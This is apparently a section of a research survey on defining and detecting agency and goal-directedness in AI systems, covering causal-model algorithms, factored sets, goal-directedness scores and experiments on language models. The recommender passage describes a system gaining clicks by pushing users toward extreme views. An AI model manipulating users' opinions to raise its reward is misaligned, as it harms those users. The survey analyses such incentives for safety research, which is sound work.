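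If each agent instead chooses assuming that the other will adapt, both choose 1, and the single-agent model is valid. With this foresight, two agents with the same utility behave as one, but the actor and the critic, whose utilities differ, would no longer do so. A shared utility is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to behave as one agent. Algorithm 2 uses terminal edges to group variables into agents, so it separates the actor from the critic and merges the person with the robot.

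### Relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measurement of agency is possible without choices that the system itself doesn't settle. They start from a common definition with four conditions and claim that each depends on such a choice:

- *A boundary.* A person's stick may count as part of the person or of the surroundings. For a learning system with a neural network, one can include the whole network or only its last layers, and the system's best policy can change with the boundary.
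- *Being the source of its actions.* Here they rely on Kenton and colleagues' point that the result depends on the variables in the causal model.
- *A goal.* One can describe any system as pursuing something, even a rock that "wants" to roll downhill. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle.
- *Adaptation.* A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, but it never changes as a function. Whether this counts as adapting depends on which changes one considers relevant.

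They call a set of these choices a *reference frame*. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave it to later work to define frames formally and to find a principle for choosing among them.

The delivery robot supports much of this, since how many agents it counts as depends on the frame. But both the larger and smaller models predict that the robot will switch to the ramp if the lift slows down and nobody interferes with the critic. The robot adapts in either frame, and the frame determines which part of the system we credit for it.

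The choice of frame, such as whether to treat a country as one agent, can also affect how accurate predictions are. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They then made pollution less attractive to citizens, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared this model with a baseline that assumed nothing would change. The single-agent model's error was 89% lower than the baseline's when the median vote decided each country's level, but 9% higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided it.

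Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more skeptical. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a chosen formal model fits a system. A mouse that runs toward cheese might want that piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or relief from hunger. An experimenter could swap the cheese for another food, but each experiment distinguishes only between goals that someone has thought to separate.

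Another way to avoid relativity would be to look for agency inside the system. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, criticize approaches that model agents from outside, including Kenton and colleagues', because predicting behavior doesn't explain what causes it. This objection applies less to Kenton and colleagues, whose experiments test causes, than to methods that only fit a record of behavior. In Ohmura and colleagues' model, coarse states such as beliefs and desires follow their own laws and set targets, and feedback moves the physical system toward those targets. The model takes the distinction between system and environment as given, so it still depends on the first of Abel and colleagues' choices.

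*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) proposes a simpler criterion. A system is an agent if its observations influence it (plasticity) and it can influence what it will observe (empowerment). The paper proves that a system's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity, so whenever the system meets the criterion, its environment does too. The delivery robot's building would therefore also be an agent. The criterion gives a definite result for a given boundary, but it doesn't help choose the boundary or decide which side is the agent.

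### Does a factored set remove the choice?

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest translating their theory of collective agency into Garrabrant's framework. Every partition counts as a variable in that framework, so the translation should at least remove the dependence on a list of variables. The modeler still decides which differences between worlds to include.

If the factors for the delivery robot are the lift's speed and the customer's wish, the four worlds are the four rows of the table. The critic's predictions differ in every row, so they put each world in its own group. The action divides the worlds into two groups. The predictions and the action both have both factors in their history, so they are simultaneous. Because the predictions determine the action, the predictions alone give the same partition as the predictions together with the action. As with the competing firms, the model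 needs another factor to separate the actor from the critic, such as whether a person swaps the predictions before the actor uses them.

The result still depends on the factorization. The customer's wish and the action also form a factorization of the four worlds, because together they determine the lift's speed. For instance, if the customer wants an early delivery and the robot takes the ramp, the lift must be slow. In this factorization, the action shares no factor with the wish and comes before the lift's speed. The robot no longer seems to adapt to its customer, and the lift seems to adapt to both the customer and the robot.

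Records of many deliveries can sometimes show which factorization is right, by the same reasoning as for the telegraph. That reasoning fails if half of all lifts are fast or half of all customers want early deliveries. An experimenter could settle the question more directly by slowing the lift to see whether the robot changes its route, then forcing the robot onto the ramp to see whether the lift slows down.

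Even with the right factorization, someone has to decide which partition is the system's decision. Suppose there is a third kind of lift that is exactly as quick as the ramp, and that the actor takes the lift when the predictions are equal. With this lift, the robot's route doesn't affect its reward, and the action no longer depends on the customer's wish. The predictions still depend on that wish, since both are 0.26 if the customer wants an early delivery and 0.74 for a late one.

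The translated terminal-edge test requires a decision to stop responding to a goal once the decision can no longer affect that goal. The action passes as the robot's decision, with the reward as its goal. The predictions fail, although they determine which way the robot goes. The factored set contains both partitions and gives no reason to prefer either.

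## Thermostats, frozen policies and recommenders: whether the process that made a system counts

A modeler chooses which variables to include and how much of the system's past to model. For simple devices, the choice about the past can determine whether the model contains an agent.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater someone has rewired to cool the room. Suppose the thermostat switches the heater on below 20 °C and off above it. At 18 °C it now switches the heater on, the room gets colder, and the heater stays on. The right rule would be to switch the heater on above 20 °C, but the thermostat keeps its old rule, so by their definition it isn't an agent. *The Road to Wanting*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, describes a similar case in which the thermometer sticks at 67 °F and the thermostat keeps running the heater.

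If the designers had known that the heater would cool, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. As with the thermometer and its blueprint, the two verdicts differ because the two models use different mechanism variables. In one model, the mechanism is the circuit in the box, and the experimenter changes the heater after the factory has built the thermostat. In the other, the mechanism is which circuit the factory builds, and the experimenter changes the heater early enough for the designers to know about it.

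The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Training adjusts the system's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behavior, and engineers often freeze them afterwards. The delivery robot in the actor-critic example was trained with a fast lift and a customer who wants early deliveries. If the lift slows down after the weights are frozen, the robot still takes it, although the ramp would now earn more reward. A robot trained with the slow lift would take the ramp. So Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

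Including the past doesn't turn everything into an agent. The rock that happens to block a pipe still fails the test, but a plug that a plumber cut to fit passes it together with the plumber. In the comments on Kenton and colleagues' online summary, Tom Everitt described the thermostat as inheriting its agency from its designers. He hoped to develop a separate idea of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. People would qualify because they can adapt to a new world without evolving again, but ants probably wouldn't.

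Roman Leventov, commenting on the same summary, thought most readers would find it strange to call a device plus its history an agent, since they think of agents as physical objects. He suggested "consequentialist" as a less loaded word.

### A frozen policy that plays to win

A more serious objection is that a frozen policy can still pursue a goal competently and dangerously. A chess program with fixed weights can beat nearly everyone, whatever moves they try. It would play badly if someone changed how the knight moves and it had no way to detect the change, but it would be just as strong under the usual rules.

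Turner, in *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, recommends calling the trained system a "policy" until someone finds out how it works. He compares calling it an agent before then to a detective calling a suspect a criminal. But he accepts that a policy might plan internally, for example by searching three steps ahead for the actions that lead to the most diamonds, and would call that computation agentic. By this standard, freezing a policy's weights doesn't affect whether it is agentic.

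Kenton and colleagues reply that, for detecting goal-directed behavior, the relevant notion of agency often includes the process that created the system, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. This is a good answer for someone deciding whether to start a training run, which is what their incentive diagrams are for, but it helps less with a finished system. Suppose every fast lift in training had a green door. The training process adapts to reward, so the algorithms would label reward as its utility, but the policy may have learned to head for green doors. In a building where the green door belongs to a slow lift, the robot may take that lift anyway, so the goal of the process is a poor guide to its behavior.

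History can also lead to the opposite verdict on frozen systems. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that an agent must have learned to respond to features of its surroundings, which excludes thermostats. Butlin adds that the learning must be sensitive to *instrumental value*, meaning that the system learns to produce an output because that output leads to situations where more reward is available. A program that learned Atari games from the score meets this condition, since a move may add no points and still be necessary for a high score later. AlexNet, a program that learned to label images from correctly labeled examples, doesn't meet it, because its answers have no effect on which image comes next.

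For Butlin, an output is an action if it has the right kind of history, so the game-playing program remains an agent after its learning stops. The two accounts disagree about several systems:

| System | Would adapt by itself | Would adapt with its making included | Agent because of instrumental learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| thermostat | no | yes | no |
| frozen game-playing policy | no | yes | yes |
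| copy trained to imitate that policy | no | yes, if someone also remakes the copy | no |
| frozen image classifier | no | yes | no |
| learner on a slot machine | yes | yes | generally no |

The second and third columns use Kenton and colleagues' definition. The classifier meets it when its training is included because different labels would have produced different answers, just as a different reward changes the critic's predictions. The slot machine learner is one of their examples of an agent. Butlin generally excludes such learners because pulling an arm doesn't change the situation they face next.

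The imitation is the hardest case for Butlin's account, which counts only the original as an agent even if the imitation behaves the same way in every situation and does the same damage. Butlin also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the replica would be an agent immediately because it would adapt as readily as anyone else.

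Other accounts ignore a system's history and consider how it produces its behavior. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) defines an agent by its internal architecture. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that reinforcement learning systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead may reasonably count as acting for reasons. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition", which an animal meets when it seeks food. Different sensations lead the animal to seek food in many ways, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those behaviors, so describing them as food-seeking adds something. A thermostat seems to fail this condition because one account of its switch covers everything it does.

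Butlin objects to judging agency by the reasoning that immediately precedes an output. Neither AlexNet nor the Atari program does much such reasoning, so it can't explain why only one of them is an agent. But a frozen system that searches ahead can be dangerous because of that search, however the system was made. Knowing that different training would have given it a different policy doesn't tell us whether it searches.

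### A language model that changes its plan

Even the claim that a frozen language model's policy doesn't adapt is questionable. Suppose someone asks a model to free up disk space without losing any files, and it plans to use a command that moves old files to a backup drive. If the prompt adds that the command now deletes those files, the model plans to compress them instead, with no change to its weights.

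Turner defines the policy as the mapping from everything the model receives to the probabilities of its outputs. The warning is part of what the model receives, so it doesn't change this mapping. But if we separate the warning from the list of files, then for each warning the same weights give a different rule for turning a list of files into commands. The decision rule has adapted to a change in what the model's actions do if we take it to be the rule that applies once the model has read the warning, but not if we take it to be the whole mapping.

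Everitt's argument from repetition supports the second choice. We could let the model try the command over twenty rounds in one conversation and see what happens to the files, instead of warning it. Its rule for the last rounds would then depend on the results of the early ones. If we leave out the early rounds and merge the copies, as Kenton and colleagues do for the slot machine, we get an arrow from the command's mechanism to the model's rule. The conversation takes the place of training. A commenter on Turner's post similarly thought that whether a trained policy is itself an agent depends on whether it can do reinforcement learning within its context.

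This way of splitting the input may seem too generous. Suppose a thermostat has a switch marked "heat" and "cool", which determines its rule for responding to temperature. If the installer sets the switch correctly, the rule fits the heater, but the installer has done the adapting. A different thermostat could run the heater for five minutes, measure whether the room gets warmer, and then select its own rule. Its program is just as fixed, yet it adapts to a rewired heater without help from the people who made it.

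The language model is somewhere between these two. If the warning is false, the model changes its plan unnecessarily, and if nobody warns it, it deletes the files. The same is true of a person, and Kenton and colleagues consider people clear cases of agents partly because one can explain a change to them in ordinary language. Unlike the switch, the warning doesn't specify what to do, so the model has to work out a different plan from a fact about the command. A model that had memorized a response to that warning would also pass, which is a reason to test effects it is unlikely to have met in training.

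MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A person adapts to cold by putting on a coat, while a species may evolve thicker fur over many generations. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They place language models in the last group because the models learn from human writing in training and from instructions in the prompt. They suggest changing mechanisms at different timescales to measure how fast a system adapts. A thermostat then adapts only when a manufacturer designs a new model, and a robot with a frozen policy only when someone retrains it.

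They also suggest giving the mechanisms their own mechanism variables, to represent an agent's preferences about its own preferences. A graph of a language model could include this extra layer too. Training determines the weights, the weights and the warning determine the rule, and the rule determines the command, so the rule adapts to the warning while the weights stay frozen.

### A recommender and its model of the user

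In a recommender, how part of the system was made can matter even when everyone agrees on which part is the agent. A recommender rewarded for clicks may push users toward extreme views, because people with such views are easier to predict. Everitt and others proposed in 2021 to reward the system instead for the clicks *predicted* by a model of the user's original opinion.

In their diagram, the recommendation affects the user's later opinion, but that opinion does not affect the predicted clicks. Since no path runs from the recommendation through the later opinion to the reward, they concluded that the system has no incentive to change the user's opinion.

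Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the predictions come from. To put numbers on their argument, suppose the system can show a reader either a moderate or an extreme article first. Past readers clicked on 4 more articles after the moderate one. After the extreme one, those who changed their opinion clicked on 8 more, and the rest clicked on 2.

| Share who changed their opinion | Predicted clicks after extreme article | Predicted clicks after moderate article | Recommendation |
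|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8 | 4 | moderate |
| 50% | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 | 4 | extreme |

The more easily people change their opinions, the more clicks the fitted model predicts for the extreme article, and the policy switches at 50%. The mechanized graph has an arrow from the mechanism of the later opinion to the mechanism of predicted clicks, and another from that second mechanism to the decision rule. Kenton and colleagues interpret this path as goal-directed influence on the user.

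If one reader had unshakable opinions and the user model didn't record this, the system would still recommend the extreme article and receive a reward of 5, so it gains nothing from changing that reader's mind. But it selects the article because of how such articles changed earlier readers, so its recommendations will tend to change later readers in the same way.

The predictions could also come from a static rule for turning a user's preferences into expected clicks, which Leventov notes would remove the arrows into the mechanism of predicted clicks. Kenton and colleagues think that Everitt and his co-authors probably had some such separate procedure in mind. The ordinary diagram is the same either way, and Algorithm 2 can't distinguish the two cases. Like the arrow from slippery ice to sliding cheese, the arrow into the mechanism of predicted clicks isn't terminal, so the algorithm drops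 it and returns the same diagram that made the system look safe.

Kenton and colleagues accept that this casts doubt on incentive analysis in general, including several studies that rely on it. If two systems share a diagram but have different incentives, one can't infer those incentives from the diagram alone. They conclude that one can trust the analysis only when no arrows lead into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. A reward model fitted to people's behavior will often violate this condition. They leave open whether someone could extend the analysis to such cases.

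### When mechanisms carry information about each other

The condition is a version of one part of the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*, which is that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. The other part is that knowing one mechanism gives no information about any other. Researchers use the principle to find causal structure in data and to train systems that cope with new conditions. It also helped researchers discover the first exoplanet with water in its atmosphere.

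The fitted recommender violates both parts. Changing how easily people are swayed changes the prediction formula, and someone who knows the click rates and sees a prediction of 5 can work out that half of past readers changed their opinion.

A thermostat in someone's home satisfies the first part of the independent mechanisms principle but not the second. Rewiring the heater leaves the thermostat's circuit as it was, but in a survey of many homes, the circuit would be good evidence of whether the device it controls heats or cools, because designers matched the two. Frozen policies likewise no longer adapt to their environment but still carry information about the one that trained them. A method that assumes independent mechanisms could therefore go wrong on data about systems that have stopped adapting. Kenton and colleagues hope that Algorithm 1 can find the arrows that violate the principle,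 so that researchers apply the principle only where it holds, but an experimenter who looked only at finished thermostats would find no such arrow.

### The maker as a factor

A single factored set can model both how a system was made and how it was later used. For the thermostat, let the factors be whether the manufacturer built the heater to heat or to cool, and whether someone later reversed it, which gives four worlds. The history of the thermostat's circuit contains only the first factor, while the history of the heater's present effect contains both. The circuit therefore comes strictly before the heater's present effect and is orthogonal to the reversal. For the thermostat that tests its heater, the selected rule has both factors in its history. The same model thus shows both what the designers took into account and what the device can respond to.

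It doesn't show which of these makes something an agent. Suppose the box is labelled "for heaters" or "for coolers". The label divides the four worlds the same way the circuit does, so the two are the same variable, although nobody would call a label a decision.

For the frozen robot and the language model, we can make the result of training a factor and condition on it. Once we know the robot's policy, its route no longer depends on the lift, so the route's conditional history is empty. The language model's plan still depends on what the command does and whether the warning is accurate. Conditioning in this way separates exactly what is fixed from what adapts. But the thermostat with the switch has the same structure as the language model, with the installer's care in place of the warning's accuracy.

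MacDermott and colleagues mention another factored-set reading, in which an object-level variable is more detailed than its mechanism, so the mechanism can be worked out from it. This fits a long record of temperatures and switching, from which one could work out the thermostat's rule, but not a single moment, since knowing only that the heater is on isn't enough to identify the rule.

For the recommender, let one factor be how easily people change their opinions. If the system fits its predictions to past clicks, this factor is in the history of its recommendation. If it uses a fixed formula and an independent measure of the user's original opinion, the recommendation is orthogonal to that factor. The factored set therefore distinguishes two systems that share a game graph. It requires the factors to be independent, but not the mechanisms. However, a newspaper poll of how many people changed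 their minds also has this factor in its history, even though it doesn't recommend anything.

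## Trained networks and language models: what detection experiments have found

A trained network is a harder test for both methods than the invented mice, thermostats and recommenders discussed so far, because nobody wrote its rules and they aren't known in advance. Kenton and colleagues test their algorithms only on worked examples with known answers. Garrabrant and his later co-authors give definitions and proofs but no data. No published study since then appears to have applied either method directly to a trained network. The closest experiments measure how strongly a system pursues a goal, and most don't change the effects of the system's actions.

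### How many experiments the mouse needs

One likely reason is the amount of computation Algorithm 1 requires. To draw its arrows, it has to leave each variable free in turn and try every combination of settings for the others.

The mouse-on-ice example has six variables. The three object-level variables (the mouse's direction, its position and whether it finds cheese) and the decision rule have two values each. The ice rule and the cheese rule have four each, if we count only deterministic rules. Leaving the decision rule free while fixing the other five variables in every combination therefore takes 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 128 experiments. Each object-level variable also takes 128, and the ice rule and the cheese rule take 64 each, for a total of 640.

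A simulator can easily run 640 experiments, but the number grows quickly. If every variable and every rule had only two settings, a system with three object-level variables would need 192 experiments and one with four would need 1,024. The actor-critic robot, which has six, would need 24,576, and a system with ten would need more than ten million. Most rules have more than two settings. A yes-or-no variable can follow any of 16 deterministic rules if it has two yes-or-no causes, 256 if it has three and 65,536 if it has four.

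If an experimenter assumes that events in a single round never change a rule, studying the mouse's decision rule takes much less work. The experimenter then needs to try only the 16 combinations of ice rule and cheese rule, which also cover both parts of the terminal-edge test. But the mouse has to learn again under each combination, so a network that adapts only through training needs 16 training runs.

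Noise increases the number of rounds needed, because the algorithm compares exact probabilities and an experimenter has to estimate them from samples. Suppose we want to check that the mouse's direction doesn't affect whether it finds cheese once its position is fixed. The other four variables have 64 combinations of settings, and a difference under any one of them produces an arrow. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of a false arrow is about 96%. A stricter threshold reduces this risk but requires more rounds for each setting.

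### How many factorizations a computer would have to search

Garrabrant's method needs no interventions, so its data are easier to collect, but the search is difficult. Garrabrant counted the factorizations of small sets, and the table compares these counts with the number of partitions, where each partition is a possible variable.

| Worlds | Factorizations | Partitions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 |
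| 8 | 1,681 | 4,140 |
| 12 | 13,638,241 | 4,213,597 |
| 16 | 181,880,899,201 | 10,480,142,147 |

Eight worlds have one factorization with a single factor of eight groups, 840 with one factor of two groups and one of four, and 840 with three factors of two groups each. Just four yes-or-no variables produce sixteen worlds. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences didn't list these factorization counts, and he added them in 2021.

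These counts understate the problem, because a model may have more worlds than the data can distinguish. The list of facts to be explained can also be enormous, since a complete list includes, for every triple of partitions, whether the first two are orthogonal given the third. Eight worlds have about 71 billion such triples. The telegraph example needed only two facts, which a person selected.

Searching through models can only show that a proposed order doesn't follow from the facts. Garrabrant suggests that a computer could show that an order does follow by searching for proofs like the ones he found by hand, but he doesn't know whether anyone could make this search efficient.

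The method also depends on exact independences. Training usually leaves a network with small errors, which need not be equally common in every situation. Two quantities that would be independent in an error-free network may be only nearly independent in a trained one, and the theory treats nearly independent quantities as dependent.

### Scoring behavior against a goal

Researchers have used simpler measures to quantify goal-directedness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior.

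Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. They calculate its score in four steps:

1. Pick a possible goal, such as finding the cheese.
2. For each average success rate that a mouse could have, find the most random behavior that achieves it. This gives a range of predictions, from a mouse that always avoids the cheese to one that always reaches it.
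3. Choose the prediction that best fits the real mouse. Here it is a mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to the mouse's choices, and subtract the same quantity for a coin toss.

The result is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2 and the maximum for a choice between two options. Multiplying all the utilities by the same number doesn't change the score, and the score is zero for any goal the system can't affect.

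MEG does not distinguish the live mouse from the clockwork mouse in the ice example, where the mouse sees nothing before it chooses. When the cheese is mostly on the right, both mice go right every time and score 0.69. If the cheese moves to the left and the live mouse learns of it, the live mouse goes left and still scores 0.69. The clockwork mouse keeps going right, which is now the worst choice, but it also scores 0.69, because under MEG a system that always avoids a goal is as goal-directed as one that always reaches it.

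We can separate the two mice by pooling both situations and fitting a single prediction to them. The live mouse then scores 0.69, and the clockwork mouse scores zero because no single attitude toward cheese predicts the clockwork mouse's choices better than chance. This calculation isn't in the paper, but MacDermott and colleagues suggest that applying MEG to data from interventions could distinguish true goals from spurious ones. They leave this to future work.

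MEG also lacks the terminal-edge test's ability to distinguish a means from an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if some intermediate variables block every path from a decision to a target, the score for those variables is at least as high as the score for the target. The mouse's position on the ice blocks the only path from its choice to the cheese, so that position scores at least as high as the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage because a system working toward something next week must also appear to be working toward something tomorrow, so an observer needn't watch it for a week.

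Their experiments used policies for a grid of four rows and ten columns, with the goal in the top right corner and a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes blows the agent toward the cliff. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 90%, the score for the best-fitting goal dropped from 26.1 to 0.09. They then took optimal policies and enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies do well with a larger goal, which makes success weaker evidence of a purpose. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policies always went to the nearest goal squares, so they looked like the policies of an agent that wanted only those squares. The experiment didn't test whether the other goal squares mattered too, which blocking the nearest ones would show.

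MacDermott and colleagues describe Kenton and colleagues' algorithm as theoretical and their own as straightforward to implement. MEG also doesn't require labeling some variables as mechanisms, and it gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no. But it does require running different policies in the environment, and the calculation may be impractical for large problems. The result also depends on which variables are chosen. Every policy without randomness is fully goal-directed toward its own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would mean little.

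### Whether language models use their abilities

A low score can mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the share of its possible improvement over random behavior that a system actually achieves:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

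In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so a random tower averages 15 cm. Suppose a model could reach 17 cm by measuring as carefully as it can, but its towers average 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

The model can measure each block any number of times, but the readings are noisy. For an 8 cm block, one reading is typically off by 0.8 cm and the average of 16 readings by 0.2 cm. Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model can measure by giving it a separate task in which it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 towers using the errors it made. Other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and to build such towers while the environment replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant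 text from Wikipedia.

The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 90 runs per model for each task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, even though it wrote that it should probably measure more, and built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when told exactly which ones to build, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat.

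These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful, and it ranked the models similarly across tasks, which suggests that it measures something stable. But the scores concern only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short, and stopping its measurements early could serve that aim.

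The experiment also doesn't test whether a model adapts to the effects of its actions, because those effects stay the same throughout each task, though they would be easy to vary. If a model measures blocks to build a better tower, it should measure each block once when readings are exact, several times when they are noisy, and not at all when they are unrelated to the block's height. A model that took the same number of readings in all three cases would, like the clockwork mouse, not be adapting to the effects of its actions.

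### A key that no longer opens anything

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closest to such a test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to move one step at a time through grids toward a goal square. They gave the model the whole grid as text.

The model's moves became less accurate as the task got harder. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 79% of the time on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests the model wasn't just relying on habits such as preferring to go right.

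Some grids had a locked door in front of the goal and a key that opened it. In all 100 runs, the model picked up the key and reached the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked it up in 17% of runs. The model had therefore picked up the key mostly as a means to the goal. Removing the door resembles the first part of the terminal-edge test, which cuts a variable off from its effects.

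The remaining 17% is harder to interpret. When the model made a wrong move in these grids, it moved toward the key three times out of four. Another set of grids had two equally short paths to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up this key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in matching grids without a key, but with about 100 runs of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance.

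Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Algorithm 1 can't represent such a weak attraction. It would count a useless key as one of the model's goals, on a par with the goal square, if it detected any response to the key and that response disappeared when the model's moves had no effect. A language model that goes for useless keys doesn't respond optimally, so Kenton and colleagues' guarantee of a correct graph doesn't apply to it.

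Removing the door changes what the model sees as well as what the key does, so the model can work out from the grid that the key is useless. A stricter experiment would leave the key and the door in place and change only what the key does.

### Looking for a map inside the model

A model can also fail because its beliefs about its situation are wrong. If it misjudges where the goal is, a step in the wrong direction may still be a sensible attempt to reach it. Arghal and colleagues therefore tried to read the model's beliefs from its internal activity. They trained *probes*, small networks that take this activity as input and predict some fact, in this case what each square of the grid contains.

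The best probe identified up to 76% of squares correctly. It placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but was less reliable about walls. A simpler linear probe identified only 39% of squares correctly. After the model had written out its reasoning, the better probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the model's next move rose from 42% to 66%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

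Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the decoded maps. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an imprecise picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because two of the four directions in an open grid often lead toward the goal, so a map that misplaces the goal slightly will make some wrong moves look right by chance. The model's moves also usually fit the real grid better than they fit the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues get a closer fit by allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

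They also ran preliminary interventions, replacing parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing activity in a single layer where the probes had read the map had no effect. So the probes show that information about the grid is present, but not that the model uses it there to choose its moves.

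One theoretical reason to expect some kind of map is a result, cited by Garrabrant and colleagues, that any system able to generalize beyond its training conditions must have learned a causal model. A network that adapted well to many changes in its actions' effects should then contain information about those effects. Arghal and colleagues mention earlier work that found a representation of the board in a network trained to predict Othello moves. Changing that representation changed the network's predictions, which is stronger evidence than a probe alone would provide. They also cite signs of forward planning in language models and other kinds of networks.

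Internal evidence matters because behavior is a limited guide to goals. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that the gap between an agent's model of the world and the real world limits how much an observer can infer about the agent's goal from its behavior. But a 2016 result shows that experiments on behavior can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer can design the environments and the agent acts optimally and generalizes perfectly to new ones. Arghal and colleagues think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions, which are close to Kenton and colleagues' assumptions.

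| Study | Systems | Do the effects of actions change? | What an experimenter needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDermott and colleagues | policies for a small grid | no | the ability to run other policies in the same environment |
| Everitt and colleagues | eight language models | no | a separate test for each ability |
| Arghal and colleagues | one language model | partly, when the key becomes useless | access to internal activity, for the probes |

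All three take much less work than a full run of Algorithm 1 on a system with many variables. But in each, the researchers choose a decision and one or more possible goals at the start, whereas Kenton and colleagues' algorithms have to find both. Jørgensen and colleagues did change the incentives in their simulation of voting countries and test predictions about the response, but the simulated citizens followed rules that the researchers had written.

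### A test for both methods

The mouse on the ice would be a good first test, because researchers could examine both methods using one small network. The following design doesn't come from any of the papers.

Suppose the mouse is a small neural network with a memory. It plays in blocks of 50 rounds, and the ice rule and the cheese rule stay the same within a block. The network is not given these rules, but after each round it receives information about where it ended up and whether it found cheese. We train it on many blocks with different rules and then freeze its weights. If the training works, the network uses the early rounds of each block to learn the rules, and its choice in the last round depends on what it has learned.

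Two other networks serve as controls. One trains only on blocks where the ice takes it to the side it chose and the cheese is on the right, so it should always go right. The other learns from labeled examples to point to the side with the cheese, whatever the ice does, so like a gauge it responds to the cheese but not to the effect of its own choice.

For the causal test, we run each network under all 16 combinations of ice rule and cheese rule, with 100 blocks for each, and record its choice in the last round. This takes 80,000 rounds per network and estimates how often the network goes right, to within about ten percentage points. The first network should change direction with the cheese when its choice matters, but not when the ice always takes it to the same side. The second should never change direction. The third should follow the cheese in both cases, so the terminal-edge test should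 reject it.

The first network might also fail the test, like the mouse that heads for the cheese out of habit when its choice makes no difference. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents break such ties in a fixed order, but training does not reward the network for doing so. The experiment would show whether trained networks do it anyway.

*The factored-set test* uses only observations. The ice and the cheese vary from block to block, as they did from barn to barn in the earlier example, and in 80% of blocks the ice takes the mouse where it chose to go. The log has two unlabelled columns, one for the side with the cheese and one for the network's choice in the last round. For a network that always chose correctly, Garrabrant's method would again put the cheese strictly before the choice.

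A real network will make some mistakes. Suppose it chooses wrongly 2% of the time when right is the better choice and 6% of the time when left is better. Its choice then matches the side with the cheese in 79.6% of blocks when the cheese is on the right and 75.6% when it is on the left. Whether the two columns match now depends on where the cheese is, so the method can't infer an order. With a few hundred blocks, the method would probably miss this dependence and give the correct order. With about 4,000, it would usually detect the dependence and give no order. Repeating the training with different random starting weights would show how often this happens.

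As with the barns, this order alone isn't enough to identify the network as an agent. We also need the translated terminal-edge test, with the two rules as known factors. Because the experimenter chooses the rules independently, this test gives the same results as the causal test for the network's choice and has the same problem with ties.

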